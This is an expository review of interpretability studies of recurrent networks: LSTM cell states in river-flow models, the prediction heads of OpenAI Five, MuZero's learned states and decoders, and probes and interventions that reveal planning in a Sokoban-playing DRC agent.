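Traditional models of a whole catchment track about two to six quantities, while many LSTMs for river flow have between 20 and 365 cells. De la Fuente and colleagues designed a variant, HydroLSTM, to test whether fewer cells would be enough. In nine of ten American catchments, HydroLSTM with one cell matched the performance of a standard LSTM, which usually needed more cells and in three cases needed sixteen. However, HydroLSTM's gates can receive up to 256 days of past weather directly, so the single cell doesn't have to hold all of the model's memory.

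*Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (Wang and Gupta, 2026) made a broader comparison, with a separate model for each of 513 American catchments. Standard LSTMs with one unit had a median skill score of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match. The score was about 0.88 with two units and changed little with up to five. Models built from units that conserve water followed the same pattern. A third state sometimes helped in catchments with a lot of snow.

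The British LSTM had to cover 669 catchments with one set of weights, so it may need more than two cells. Still, if two numbers are enough to predict the flow of a typical river, the network doesn't need separate records of all four soil layers. A probe could recover all four partly because their moisture levels rise and fall together. In their reply to the referee, Lees and colleagues argue that soil moisture must have been useful to the network because it appears in the cell state. But they also report that the state often contains something like a counter of the days since the input began. They didn't alter the decoded soil moisture to see whether the predicted flow changed.

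The case for snow is stronger, because models of some catchments can't predict flow well without representing it. Wang and Gupta tested a model with a single soil-like store and no way to hold snow, and its median score was 0.67 in low-lying catchments but 0.31 in high ones. A model with a single snow store, trained first on snow data, scored 0.86 in the high catchments. A network that predicts flow well in the mountains therefore almost certainly keeps some equivalent of snow storage.

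Even when one cell is enough to predict flow, accurate predictions don't determine the values in that cell. De la Fuente and colleagues trained twenty one-cell models of a snowy Colorado catchment from different random starting weights. The models predicted flow well, but the values in their cells followed no consistent pattern over time. This happens because the output is the product of a gate and a function of the cell. An output of 0.2 can come from a gate at 0.5 and a cell term of 0.4, or from a gate at 0.25 and a cell term of 0.8.

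### Water balances and second targets

Requiring the network to conserve mass can narrow the possibilities. In *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built PECAN, a network whose cells represent stores of water on a grid. One version can gain water only from precipitation, and another can also gain it from unobserved sources. They trained both on flow alone, using two gauges in a snowy Colorado watershed.

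PECAN predicted flow at the outlet about as accurately as the comparison models, and its stores rose and fall in a similar way to reference soil moisture. But it removed the winter's snow from the system too early instead of holding it until spring. The network includes a path for water that never reaches the river, meant for losses such as evaporation, so accounting for all the water doesn't guarantee that it stays in the right store.

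Researchers can also train networks directly on snowpack and soil water. *Hierarchical Conditional Multi-Task Learning for Streamflow Modeling* (2024) treats both as intermediate variables in predicting flow, and describes earlier networks that learned flow together with evaporation or water temperature. If a network trained on flow already held snow and soil moisture in a readable form, adding them as targets should reduce its accuracy only slightly. Results so far suggest that combining accuracy with readable states is not easy. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) reports that neither physical constraints nor analysis after training has resolved the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

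A model unit trained first on snow may no longer represent snow after it is trained on flow. Wang and Gupta combined a snow unit and a soil unit, then tuned them on flow alone. They caution against reading the tuned units as literal snow and soil stores, because the tuning can change what each unit does. They recommend training and testing models on several measurements at once, including snow, soil moisture and groundwater, so that researchers can judge the match to each store separately from the accuracy of the flow predictions.

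## Prediction heads attached to game-playing agents

Researchers sometimes attach auxiliary heads to game-playing agents to predict, for instance, who will win. They can let a head's error change the agent, or block it with a stop-gradient so that the head doesn't influence what the agent learns. If the error changes the agent, we can't use the head's accuracy to determine what the agent would have encoded from training on reward alone. The same problem arises with a river model trained on snow as well as flow, because we can't use it to determine what training on flow alone would have produced.

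OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019, had heads of both kinds. In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes defend bases in opposite corners of a map, and a team wins by destroying the main structure in the other team's base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the network. Each hero is controlled by its own copy of a 4,096-unit LSTM, with the same weights as the other copies but a separate hidden state. Every 0.13 seconds, each copy receives about 16,000 values describing the visible part of the game and chooses an action. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 steps.

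The LSTM learned from reward, and it both chose actions and predicted value. The reward covered much more than winning. A team earned 5 points for a win, 2.25 to 4.5 for each enemy tower and 6 for each barracks, and it received two-thirds of a building's points gradually as the building lost health. Berner and colleagues also subtracted the other team's average reward, so a team lost points when it lost a building. The fall of a particular building therefore counted toward the summed reward that the network learned to predict, although it was not a separate training target.

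### Heads with and without a gradient

It is hard to tell from an agent's actions whether it plans to attack a tower or is just doing as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. To investigate, Berner and colleagues attached small networks to the LSTM's output. These heads predicted whether the team would win, how each hero's total resources would rank within the team at the end, and whether that hero would soon help destroy each enemy building.

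Let θ be the weights of the LSTM, L_agent the error from the agent's own training, and L_head the error of one head. Training changes θ according to the combined gradient

∇_θ L_agent + w ∇_θ L_head

where w sets how strongly the head influences the LSTM. The head's own weights learn from L_head in any case. A stop-gradient sets w to zero, and Berner and colleagues used one for the resource and building heads. For the win head, they kept a very small positive w "for historical reasons".

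A small w can still have a large effect. If many different hidden states would serve the agent equally well, L_agent doesn't favour any of them, so even a tiny w pushes the network towards those that make the winner easier to predict. The size of w mainly affects how quickly the network moves towards them, and OpenAI Five trained for ten months. Berner and colleagues don't report a comparison with w at zero, so we can't tell from the win head how readable the winner would have been without it.

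The stop-gradient kept the resource head's error from adjusting the LSTM's weights, but the head still influenced the games from which the agent learned. A scripted part of the system used the head's predictions to decide which heroes should buy items for the whole team.

### Labels from the head's own predictions

The training data arrived in segments of 256 steps, or about 34 seconds of play. By the end of most segments, the game isn't over and the tower hasn't fallen, so the true label is unavailable. The team instead used the head's own prediction at the end of the segment as the label, much as temporal-difference learning uses the next prediction in place of later rewards. For the win head, every step in a game's last segment has the label 1 or 0, and every step in an earlier segment has the head's prediction at the end of that segment. A 45-minute game has about eighty segments, and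 only the last contains the result, so accurate predictions have to spread backwards from it over many rounds of training.

Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, give the rules for labels inside a segment. For an event, such as the fall of a tower, the label is

y_t = max(g · y_{t+1}, x_t)

where x_t is 1 if the event happens at step t and 0 otherwise, and g is a decay factor. For a reward of size x_t, the label is a discounted sum:

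y_t = g · y_{t+1} + x_t

Suppose a segment has five steps, g is 0.9, and a hero kills an enemy at step 3. At the end of the segment, the head outputs 0.4 for later kills. Both rules work backwards from this 0.4.

| Step | x_t | Label as an event | Label as a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
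| End of segment | | 0.40 (head's prediction) | 0.40 (head's prediction) |

Before the kill, the event label depends only on how soon the kill comes, while the reward label also includes predicted later kills. After the kill, both labels come entirely from the prediction head.

This method lets the head learn from half-minute segments about events minutes away, but its labels can be wrong or omit information. If the hidden state contains a clue to a distant event at step 1 but has lost it by the end of the segment, the label won't reflect the clue, so training doesn't teach the head to use it. A good fit to these labels is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, and researchers have to compare the predictions with what actually happened.

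### How likely and how soon

Raiman and colleagues set g to 1 − 1/900 for buildings. The agent takes 7.5 steps a second, so 900 steps take two minutes. The label is about 0.78 when an event is 30 seconds away, 0.61 at 60 seconds and 0.47 at 90 seconds.

The head can't foresee every event, so it does best by predicting the average label for situations that look the same to it. If an event will happen in T steps with probability p and otherwise never, that average is

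p · g^T

An output of 0.47 could mean that a tower is certain to fall in 90 seconds or that it has a 61 percent chance of falling in 30 seconds, since 0.61 × 0.78 is also about 0.47. Berner and colleagues therefore warn against reading the building predictions as calibrated probabilities.

The same ambiguity affects changes in the output. If a tower is certain to fall in 90 seconds, the output rises from 0.47 to 0.61 over the next 30 seconds just because the event is closer. On a graph, this rise could look like a team becoming more committed to an attack. The win head doesn't have this problem because its labels don't decay.

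### Objectives 30 to 90 seconds ahead

Raiman and colleagues tested the heads on 1,000 games that the agent played against itself. They converted each output into a yes-or-no prediction, using a threshold chosen on 4,000 other games, and calculated recall and F1. They repeated this at many points in training, up to version 56,000 of the agent. Predictions of "team objectives", meaning enemy buildings that the hero would help destroy, reached their best by about version 10,000. Predictions of "enemy objectives", meaning buildings that the hero's own team would lose, improved until the end.

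The paper also reports the earliest moment at which a head correctly predicted each event. Longer training made earlier predictions possible, and the paper concludes that the agent plans 30 to 90 seconds ahead.

That range depends partly on how the researchers made the labels and scored the head's outputs. With a threshold of 0.5, even a perfect head couldn't flag an event that was certain to happen more than about 83 seconds in advance, because its output would still be too low. With a threshold of 0.3, the limit would be about 144 seconds. The paper doesn't report the threshold. Taking the earliest correct prediction for each event also favours long horizons, because a head that briefly crosses the threshold by chance gets credit for it if the event later happens.

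Part of the improvement over training may have come from the heads, which learned alongside the agent. A late version could have a better-trained head as well as a more informative hidden state. Fitting a new decoder to each saved version, with the same amount of training each time, would have separated these two effects.

### Forecasts and plans

The enemy-objective results are the clearest reason to doubt that accurate prediction implies planning. The other team decides when to attack the agent's towers, and the agent can't access the hidden states of that team's LSTMs. Yet these attacks could also be predicted from the agent's own hidden state, and the predictions kept improving after those of its own team's objectives had levelled off. Information about the course of the game must therefore have been enough to predict the fall of at least some buildings.

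Much of that information was in the input. For each visible unit, including buildings, the network receives position, health over the last sixteen steps and attack damage. If four enemy heroes are standing beside a tower that has lost half its health, a decoder could predict that the tower will fall without using the LSTM. Raiman and colleagues don't report a decoder trained on the raw observations, so their scores don't measure how much the hidden state added. Early versions of the agent provide a partial baseline, but they had already learned to process the input to some extent.

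Forecasting both kinds of event also helps the network match its training target. The agent gains points when it destroys a building and loses points when one of its own is destroyed, so predicting value accurately requires some estimate of which buildings will be destroyed. The hidden state could contain this estimate even if the agent chose each action only in response to the current situation.

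Raiman and colleagues argue that the LSTM's memory should contain information about future plans because it is one of the few things that could keep the agent's actions consistent over long periods. But the game also provides continuity. Heroes who attack a tower remain near it, and a few seconds later their inputs again show a damaged tower within reach, so a policy with no stored plan could continue the attack.

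Each training window covered only 16 steps, or about two seconds, so backpropagation never carried the error from a successful attack directly back to a hidden state from half a minute earlier. The network could still have learned to store plans, because the value target at the end of each window includes expected later rewards, and information that helps predict them can be useful in every window. But the short windows make it less obvious that the network would learn to store a decision for a whole minute.

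The predictions for individual heroes are more suggestive. In the first game against the world champions, the heads sometimes predicted that all five heroes would join an attack, and all five did. At other times they left out one or two heroes, who turned out to be busy elsewhere. In one case, two heroes attacked a tower, and the heads' predictions that they would destroy it rose. Enemy heroes then chased them away, and the predictions fell to zero. Creeps, which are small computer-controlled units, still destroyed the tower half a minute later. The predictions had tracked the heroes' part in the attack separately from the fall of the tower.

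Each of these examples fits either a plan that the agent revised or a forecast that changed when the enemies appeared. The heroes' positions would help predict who takes part. Raiman and colleagues describe a similar case in which a head predicted a hero's death, which the agent presumably had not planned, and the hero then escaped.

A useful first control would be a decoder trained only on the current observation. If a decoder trained on the LSTM's state predicted objectives much better, the LSTM's memory would have to contain something relevant. That information might still concern enemies hidden from view rather than the agent's own intentions. Testing for a plan would require an intervention, such as editing the LSTM's state so that the decoded target changes from one tower to another, then checking whether the hero goes to the new one. Neither paper reports such a test.

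A second training run provides some separate support for the win head's predictions. Berner and colleagues trained another agent from scratch and had its successive versions predict the winner during a recording of the first game against the champions. These predictions gradually approached those of the original agent, though both training runs included the small gradient from the win head.

### States that stand for imagined futures

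MuZero gives researchers a more direct way to study planning, because its designers built a search through possible futures into the agent. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) defines it with three functions:

s^0 = h(o_1, …, o_t)

r^k, s^k = g(s^{k−1}, a^k)

p^k, v^k = f(s^k)

The function h turns the observations so far into a state. The dynamics network g takes a state and a proposed action, and returns a predicted reward and the next state. The function f estimates the value of a state and gives a policy p, the probability of choosing each action. Applying g repeatedly, or "unrolling" it, follows an imagined series of moves, so g is a recurrent network whose inputs are actions.

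Training compares the predicted rewards with the real ones, the values with later results, and the policies with those chosen by the search, typically over five unrolled steps. The training error does not require a state to resemble the screen or the board. MuZero applies value equivalence, the principle that a model only has to predict value correctly.

de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing MuZero Models*, examined what such states look like in MountainCar, a task in which a car has to build up speed to get out of a valley. Two numbers describe the true state, the car's position and velocity, and MuZero's states had four. When the team plotted the encoded states in three dimensions, the grid of positions and velocities appeared as a curved sheet, stretched in some places and compressed in others. The team concludes that MuZero largely recovers the true state space without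 training on it.

But h receives the position and velocity as input, so finding them in its output isn't surprising. Even a network with random weights might turn the grid into a curved sheet. The shape of the sheet is better evidence of learning. Some states are close in position and velocity, but the car can get from one to the other only by a long route. Training moved such states far apart and placed states with similar values close together.

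The unrolled states don't contain a new observation of the car, so they are a better test of what the recurrent part has learned. The team encoded the first state of a successful run, unrolled g with the actions from that run, and compared the resulting path with the one they got by encoding every real state along the way. Across their experiments, the two paths repeatedly moved apart, and the unrolled states ended up in a completely different region.

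Despite this divergence from the encoded states, the unrolled states retained enough information to choose good actions in another test. All versions of MuZero still solved MountainCar when the agent saw the real state only once every ten steps and had to rely on unrolled states in between, although training had unrolled the model for only three steps.

### A decoder on frozen networks

If encoded and unrolled states occupy different regions, a decoder fitted to one may fail on the other. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reports an experiment in which this probably happened. It introduces EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that needs much less experience to learn Atari games. Among other changes, EfficientZero adds a consistency loss, which pulls each unrolled state towards the encoded state of the screen that actually followed.

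The researchers trained one network with the consistency loss and one without it. They then froze both, so that training a decoder could not change them, and trained a decoder on each to reconstruct the screen. Both decoders reconstructed the current screen well. From states unrolled one to five steps ahead, only the decoder for the network trained with the consistency loss could reconstruct the basic image.

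The paper attributes the failure to a shift between encoded and unrolled states. Its description suggests that the decoder learned to reconstruct screens from encoded states. If so, unrolled states from the network without the loss would have differed from those it learned on. Those unrolled states could still have contained the information in another form, and a separate decoder trained on them would have tested this.

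Some of the state information may also have been missing. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) avoided the question of what form that information takes by testing the model on its own training target. For a real state and a series of actions, the researchers added up the discounted rewards that MuZero's model predicted and compared the total with the true one. They repeated this with 30 trained agents for each of two control tasks and 20 for the Atari game Breakout.

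The error was close to zero for short series of actions and grew steadily with length, even when the agent would choose those actions and the series was no longer than those used in training. It was larger for series that the agent was unlikely to choose. He and colleagues conclude that MuZero's model is not truly value equivalent, even for its own policy. When they removed the learned policy that normally guides the search, planning with the model failed completely in two of the three environments. A state unrolled along an unlikely path may therefore lead to wrong reward predictions as well as being hard to turn into an image.

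| Test of an ordinary MuZero-type model | Encoded state | Unrolled states |
|---|---|---|
| Position and velocity in MountainCar | Largely preserved, but also in the input | Follow a different path through the state space |
| Atari screen, decoder on a frozen network | Reconstructed well | Not reconstructed |
| Predicted reward | Accurate over the next few steps | Error grows with each step and for unlikely actions |

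### When the decoder shapes the network

Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained the decoder together with the agent and let its error change the whole network. The total error was

L = L_MuZero + λ_d L_decoder + λ_c L_consistency

where the two weights λ set the influence of the added parts. They used a decoder weight of 1 and no consistency loss for the board games Go and Gomoku, and a decoder weight of 25 and a consistency weight of 1 for the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong.

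They then decoded states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 unrolled steps. In the board games, the decoded boards stayed accurate over a few steps but were blurry by twenty. The Atari images had more errors, which increased with each step, especially for small moving objects. They stayed close to the real images over five steps, the number used in training. When the team unrolled the model from the start of a game without new observations, the decoded images became very different from the real ones.

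The decoder missed some objects even before any unrolling, including the ball in Breakout. Yet the agent scored about 359 points a game, compared with the 30.5 points that *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* lists for a human player. An agent could hardly reach such a score without information about the ball, so the network must have had it in a form the decoder didn't recover. The decoder's error covers the entire image, and a ball of, say, eight pixels makes up less than a thousandth of a 96 × 96 image, so leaving it out adds very little to the error.

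The value predictions also remained reliable in some cases where the images did not. MuZero's search can continue past the end of a game because the model has no rule that stops it. In Gomoku, the decoded boards for these positions were blurry, but the predicted value still matched the true result up to about ten steps beyond the end. The state still encoded who had won but not a clear picture of the board, which is consistent with a network trained mainly to predict the result.

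Adding the decoder had no consistent effect on how well the agents played.

| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Average score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | Average score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder doesn't significantly affect play, and note that *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) found the same. The apparent advantage in Go, 89 Elo points, could easily be chance. A difference that size means scoring about 62 percent against the other agent, but when the team varied the weights of the two added losses, Go ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend.

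The reconstructions changed much more than the scores did. In Breakout, the reconstructions were mostly wrong at decoder weights up to 15 and much better at 25 and above, and the consistency loss made them much clearer. The average score stayed between 331 and 384 throughout.

The effect of the decoder weight has two possible causes. A larger weight trains the network to keep more of the image in its state, but it also makes the decoder learn faster. Guei and colleagues didn't run a version with a stop-gradient, in which a larger weight could only make the decoder learn faster, so their results don't separate the two causes.

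de Vries and colleagues also tried both kinds of added loss. In their consistency loss, they blocked the gradient through the encoder, so that unrolled states had to move towards encoded ones and not the reverse. Both losses brought the two paths in MountainCar closer together and made learning faster, although all versions reached the same final performance. With the consistency loss and a four-number state, MuZero could solve the task for up to 200 steps without a new observation, in a single training run. In CartPole, a balancing task with frequent rewards, neither loss helped. They suggest that an added target matters most when rewards are rare and give the network little guidance on how to organise its states.

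### What a shared gradient can establish

When a head's gradient reaches the network and the head predicts well, the network evidently has enough capacity to encode the information while doing its main task. If performance also stays the same, as it roughly did for Guei and colleagues, encoding the information interferes little with that task. Neither finding shows that the network would have encoded the information without the head, because training on the main task alone may not lead an agent to represent the board even when it has the capacity.

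The effect of a prediction head on how readable the state is can range from negligible to very large. In Allchin's counting tasks, it was negligible for a counter with three states and large for one with eleven. Examining only the networks with heads would not have revealed that the state of the eleven-state counter was much less readable in networks trained on reward alone.

A head's failure to predict a quantity, even when its error can reshape the network, also doesn't prove that a network trained without the head lacks that quantity. The head's error may give the quantity too little weight, as the missing ball in Breakout illustrates.

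A stop-gradient prevents a prediction head's training from putting the decoded information into the network, which is the main problem with these heads. OpenAI Five's building heads are therefore better evidence about reward training than Guei and colleagues' decoded boards, even though the boards are easier to check by eye. However, the building heads lack a comparison with the raw input. To measure the gradient's effect in MuZero, one could train one agent with the decoder's gradient and one without, freeze both, and fit new decoders to the encoded and unrolled states of each. The difference between the agents would show how much of the decoded information came from the gradient.

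## Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network: probes, interventions and circuits

Researchers studying a much smaller agent that plays Sokoban have run two tests missing from the OpenAI Five studies. They trained a decoder on the raw observations, and they edited the agent's hidden state. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Most levels in these studies have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of eight squares by eight.

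Sokoban has no opponent and no chance events, and the agent sees the whole board at every move. The current board therefore determines the best move and its value, so a perfect player could choose each move without remembering anything from earlier ones. If the hidden state contains a plan, the network must be keeping the results of its own calculations even though the task doesn't require memory.

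### A network with no planning module

*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced the network, a deep repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose state is laid out as a grid. Each square of the board has its own vector, here with 32 numbers, and the same weights update every square from its own vector and those of its eight neighbours. Each of the 32 positions in the vector forms a channel, a map with one number per square. The most studied version, DRC(3,3), stacks three such layers and runs the stack three times before each move, for a total of nine layer updates. Each run is called a tick. A final stage then converts the last layer's state into a move and an estimate of value.

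The network is built from general-purpose parts, with no search procedure or model of the game's rules. It must learn any planning from reward, without labels showing which route a box should take. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), the agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level. It loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

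The agent's behaviour gave the first hints of planning. DRC agents rival MuZero at Sokoban, although MuZero has a built-in search. They also benefit from "thinking steps", in which researchers show the network the same board again and ignore the move it chooses. In tests by Taufeeque and colleagues, six thinking steps at the start of a level raised the solve rate by 4.7 percent, while more than sixteen helped slightly less. The extra steps helped most on levels with long solutions. On levels that the network could solve only with six thinking steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without them.

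However, thinking time could help a network judge the board more accurately even if the network does not represent a sequence of future moves.

### Reading the plan one square at a time

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) for 250 million moves and set three conditions for calling it a planner. The agent has to form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its choice of moves.

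The box probe predicts the next push off each square, and a second probe predicts the direction the agent will be moving when it next steps onto that square. Both can also predict "never". The correct labels come from what the agent did in the rest of the level.

Each probe's only input is the 32 cell-state numbers at the square it classifies, so with five possible answers it has 160 weights. Bush and colleagues fitted the probes on 3,000 games, tested them on 1,000 others, and fitted the same kind of probe to the raw board for comparison. The cell-state probes had far higher macro F1 scores for both labels in all three layers. Expanding the input to the surrounding 3 × 3 patch improved the raw-board probes a lot but the cell-state probes very little, so the network evidently stores most of this information at the square it concerns.

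The comparison is uneven, because a raw-board probe for one square is given only whether that square holds a wall, a box, a target or the agent. Any network that spreads information across the board, perhaps even an untrained one, would give its probes an advantage. But limiting the raw-board probe to one square also makes the result more convincing. The direction of a future push depends on boxes, walls and targets several squares away, and a linear probe can't compute a route from a single square. The network must therefore have done most of the computation, whereas a probe on the arithmetic networks could have done the addition itself.

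Bush and colleagues then held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels and applied their probes at each of the fifteen extra ticks. The macro F1 scores rose over these ticks. Because the board didn't change, the increase came from the network's own updates rather than new observations, a distinction we can't draw from OpenAI Five's rising predictions. The score measures agreement with what the agent later did, so it shows only that a decision settles over time. The higher solve rate is the evidence that the decision also gets better.

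When the decoded directions are drawn on the board as arrows, they usually form connected paths from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues show examples in which paths grow forward from a box, backward from a target, or in several places at once. In other examples, the network first marks a short route that turns out to be blocked and then replaces it with a longer one, or changes which box goes to which target. These examples were selected, but they suggested that the network searches from both ends, a procedure that later work could look for in the weights.

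The team also probed versions of the agent saved during the first 50 million moves of training. Versions with higher probe scores solved more additional levels when given five thinking steps. Both measures rise during training, so the correlation alone is weak evidence that one depends on the other.

### Steering the agent onto the longer route

To test whether the agent uses the decoded plan, Bush and colleagues built two sets of levels in which the agent can take a short route or a long one. In the first set, the agent has to walk to the part of the board with the boxes. In the second, it has to push a box to a target. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. Each set has 25 handmade levels, or 200 with their rotations and reflections.

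The intervention uses the probe's own weights. For each answer k, the probe has a vector w_k, and adding this vector to the cell state g at square (x, y) makes the probe more likely to give that answer:

g′(x, y) = g(x, y) + w_k

The team added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route at every step. They also added a direction vector at the start of the long route until the agent had moved or pushed the box that way. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. As a control, they used vectors of similar length from randomly initialised probes.

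| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors worked surprisingly often. For the agent's route, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors, so at least one set must have succeeded in more than half of the levels. Disturbing the squares on the short route can apparently be enough to send the agent the other way. The clearest result is for the box's route in the third layer, where the probe vectors succeeded in 80.6 percent of levels and the random ones in 4.1 percent.

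The direction vector marked only the start of the long route. In the examples Bush and colleagues show, the decoded plan then changed to follow the long route, so the network had filled in the remaining squares itself. This supports the idea that the agent acts on a plan, since the edit changed a whole course of action and not just the next move. However, both routes in these levels lead to a solution, so the test doesn't show whether an edit could make the agent do something it would normally avoid.

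### Editing single steps on hard levels

Taufeeque and colleagues used standard levels from the hardest set, which agents can't solve greedily. For each square, their probes read the hidden and cell states of all three layers, 192 numbers in total. Their box label matches the one used by Bush and colleagues, but their agent label is the direction in which the agent will next leave the square rather than enter it.

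The box probe had an F1 score of 86.4 percent and the agent probe 72.3 percent. These scores pool the directions instead of averaging a separate score for each, so they aren't directly comparable with macro F1. The box probe correctly predicted at least 90 percent of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

A smaller network, DRC(1,1), has one layer and one tick per move. The paper reports an F1 score of 72.3 percent for this network's box probe in one place, but 60 percent in a comparison over thinking steps, where the larger network's probe scored 84 percent. By either score, the smaller network's plan is harder to read, especially for pushes far in the future, though it still improved with thinking time.

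The team also probed a ResNet, which has no recurrence and starts from scratch at each move. Its box probe scored 84.5 percent, almost as high as the large DRC's, so a network doesn't need a hidden state to produce a plan that a probe can read. But the DRC's plan improved from one move to the next, and the ResNet's didn't. Recurrence lets the DRC continue a plan it has already started.

For their interventions, Taufeeque and colleagues adjusted the size of each edit. If p is the probe's vector for the desired direction and h is the current activation, they computed

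h′ = h + p · max(0, α − p·h) / ‖p‖²

which is the smallest change that raises the probe's score for that direction to a chosen level α. Suppose p is (3, 4), so ‖p‖² is 25, and α is 30. If the score starts at 5, the edit adds the whole vector p. If it starts at 20, the edit adds only 0.4p. The method of Bush and colleagues would add the whole vector in both cases and raise the score to 30 and 45. Taufeeque and colleagues also set the scores for the other directions to zero, and report that they needed this more precise method to get an effect on hard levels.

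Across 24,000 tests, 49.3 percent of edits to a box's direction made the agent push the box that way. For the agent's direction, the figure was 7.1 percent. Edits seemed less likely to work when the push would trap a box, so the team also calculated a "best-case" score, which counts a success if any of the three alternative directions works. This score was 82.5 percent for boxes and 20.7 percent for the agent. But three independent attempts at the original success rates would succeed at least once in about 87 and 20 percent of cases. The higher scores could come from the extra attempts alone, so they don't show that trapped boxes explain the failures.

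The low figure for the agent seems to conflict with Bush and colleagues' success rates of 90 percent or more. Differences between the levels probably explain much of the gap. In the handmade levels, the agent could walk to the boxes by either of two routes. On a hard level, its next move often depends on which box it has to push. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network follows the box directions first and uses the agent directions as secondary guidance.

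Editing a single square also leaves the rest of the plan in place. When the team stopped intervening, the agent usually formed a better plan and followed it. In the handmade levels, Bush and colleagues had marked the whole short route and repeated the edit at every step.

### Walking in circles to gain time

The DRC sometimes gains extra thinking time without researchers adding it, by walking in a loop without touching a box, even though each move lowers its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium-difficulty levels, most of them in the first five steps.

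If the cycles give the network time to complete its plan, they should start when the plan is poor. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score averaged 51 percent at the start of a cycle, compared with 68 percent at the same time step in levels without a cycle. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and 0.60 elsewhere. The faster improvement may partly reflect the lower starting score, since a low score has more room to rise and the team matched the two groups only by time step.

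Replacing the cycles gave better evidence. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75 percent of early cycles. When the team replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60 percent of levels. The team also trained new networks with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving. As that penalty decreased, the agents stood still more often, but the total number of steps in cycles, counting those spent standing still, stayed about the same.

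An agent rewarded for solving levels can therefore learn when to delay as well as where to push. A probe found little sign of this in the hidden state. Its F1 score for detecting whether the agent was in a cycle was 31 percent, compared with 13 percent for always answering yes.

### Looking for the values of rival plans

Taufeeque and colleagues use "search" only for a process that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. An agent that refines a single plan without comparing it with others does not meet this definition, so they looked for the values of alternative plans in the network's activations.

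A probe that read the whole board predicted the network's own value estimate with R² between 0.977 and 0.997, depending on the layer. This is expected because value is one of the network's training targets. The probe could also succeed without the network storing a separate value for each plan. Each move subtracts 0.1 points, so the number of moves left almost determines the value, and the team suspects that the probe was indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on.

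Probes that read single squares had R² between 0.41 and 0.79. If the network assigned a value to each route, a map of these predictions might have shown one value along one route and a different value along a competing route. The team inspected the maps and found no such pattern. They also found little relationship between the thinking time that levels required and the number of positions examined by A*, a standard search algorithm. They concluded, with low confidence, that the DRC doesn't search in their sense. The network could still compare plans in a form that these probes miss, or by some measure other than expected reward.

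### How the weights build a plan

In a later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined how the same network constructs its plans. They inspected all 96 channels, 32 in each of the three layers, and found that many could be read without a probe. Twenty channels each stand for pushing a box in one direction, ten for the agent moving in one direction, and 29 combine several directions. They call these 59 channels path channels. When a "box right" channel is strongly active at a square, the agent later pushes a box right from that square.

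To test the importance of the path channels, the researchers erased what these channels had carried over from earlier moves and recalculated them from a single board. The solve rate fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 percent, and doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3 percent. Because the board already contains all the information needed to play, the drop measures how much the network relies on calculations from earlier moves.

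The network extends a plan through the weights between its path channels. Suppose a box stands on the first of seven squares in a row and the target is the seventh, so the agent has to push the box right from each of squares 1 to 6. Weights from the board input first activate "box right" at square 1, where the box is, and at square 6, next to the target. Other weights, which the team calls plan extension kernels, copy this activation one square to the right and one to the left. After one update, squares 1, 2, 5 and 6 are active, and after two, all six are. This is the search from both ends that Bush and colleagues had seen in the decoded arrows.

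Other weights pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a path turn. They are weaker than the weights that extend a path straight ahead, so a path normally turns only when something blocks it.

Walls, targets and boxes add negative activation at the squares where a path should end. Without it, copying would carry the path through walls and past the target. If a path runs into a wall, the extension kernels also copy the negative activation back along it, weakening the path until another direction can take over at an earlier junction. In one large level, the researchers changed the negative activation at a wall to positive, and the network then planned a route through the wall. They repeated this edit wherever a path was about to collapse in 512 levels. The edit preserved the path in 85 percent of cases in channels for distant moves and 49 percent in channels for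 moves coming up soon.

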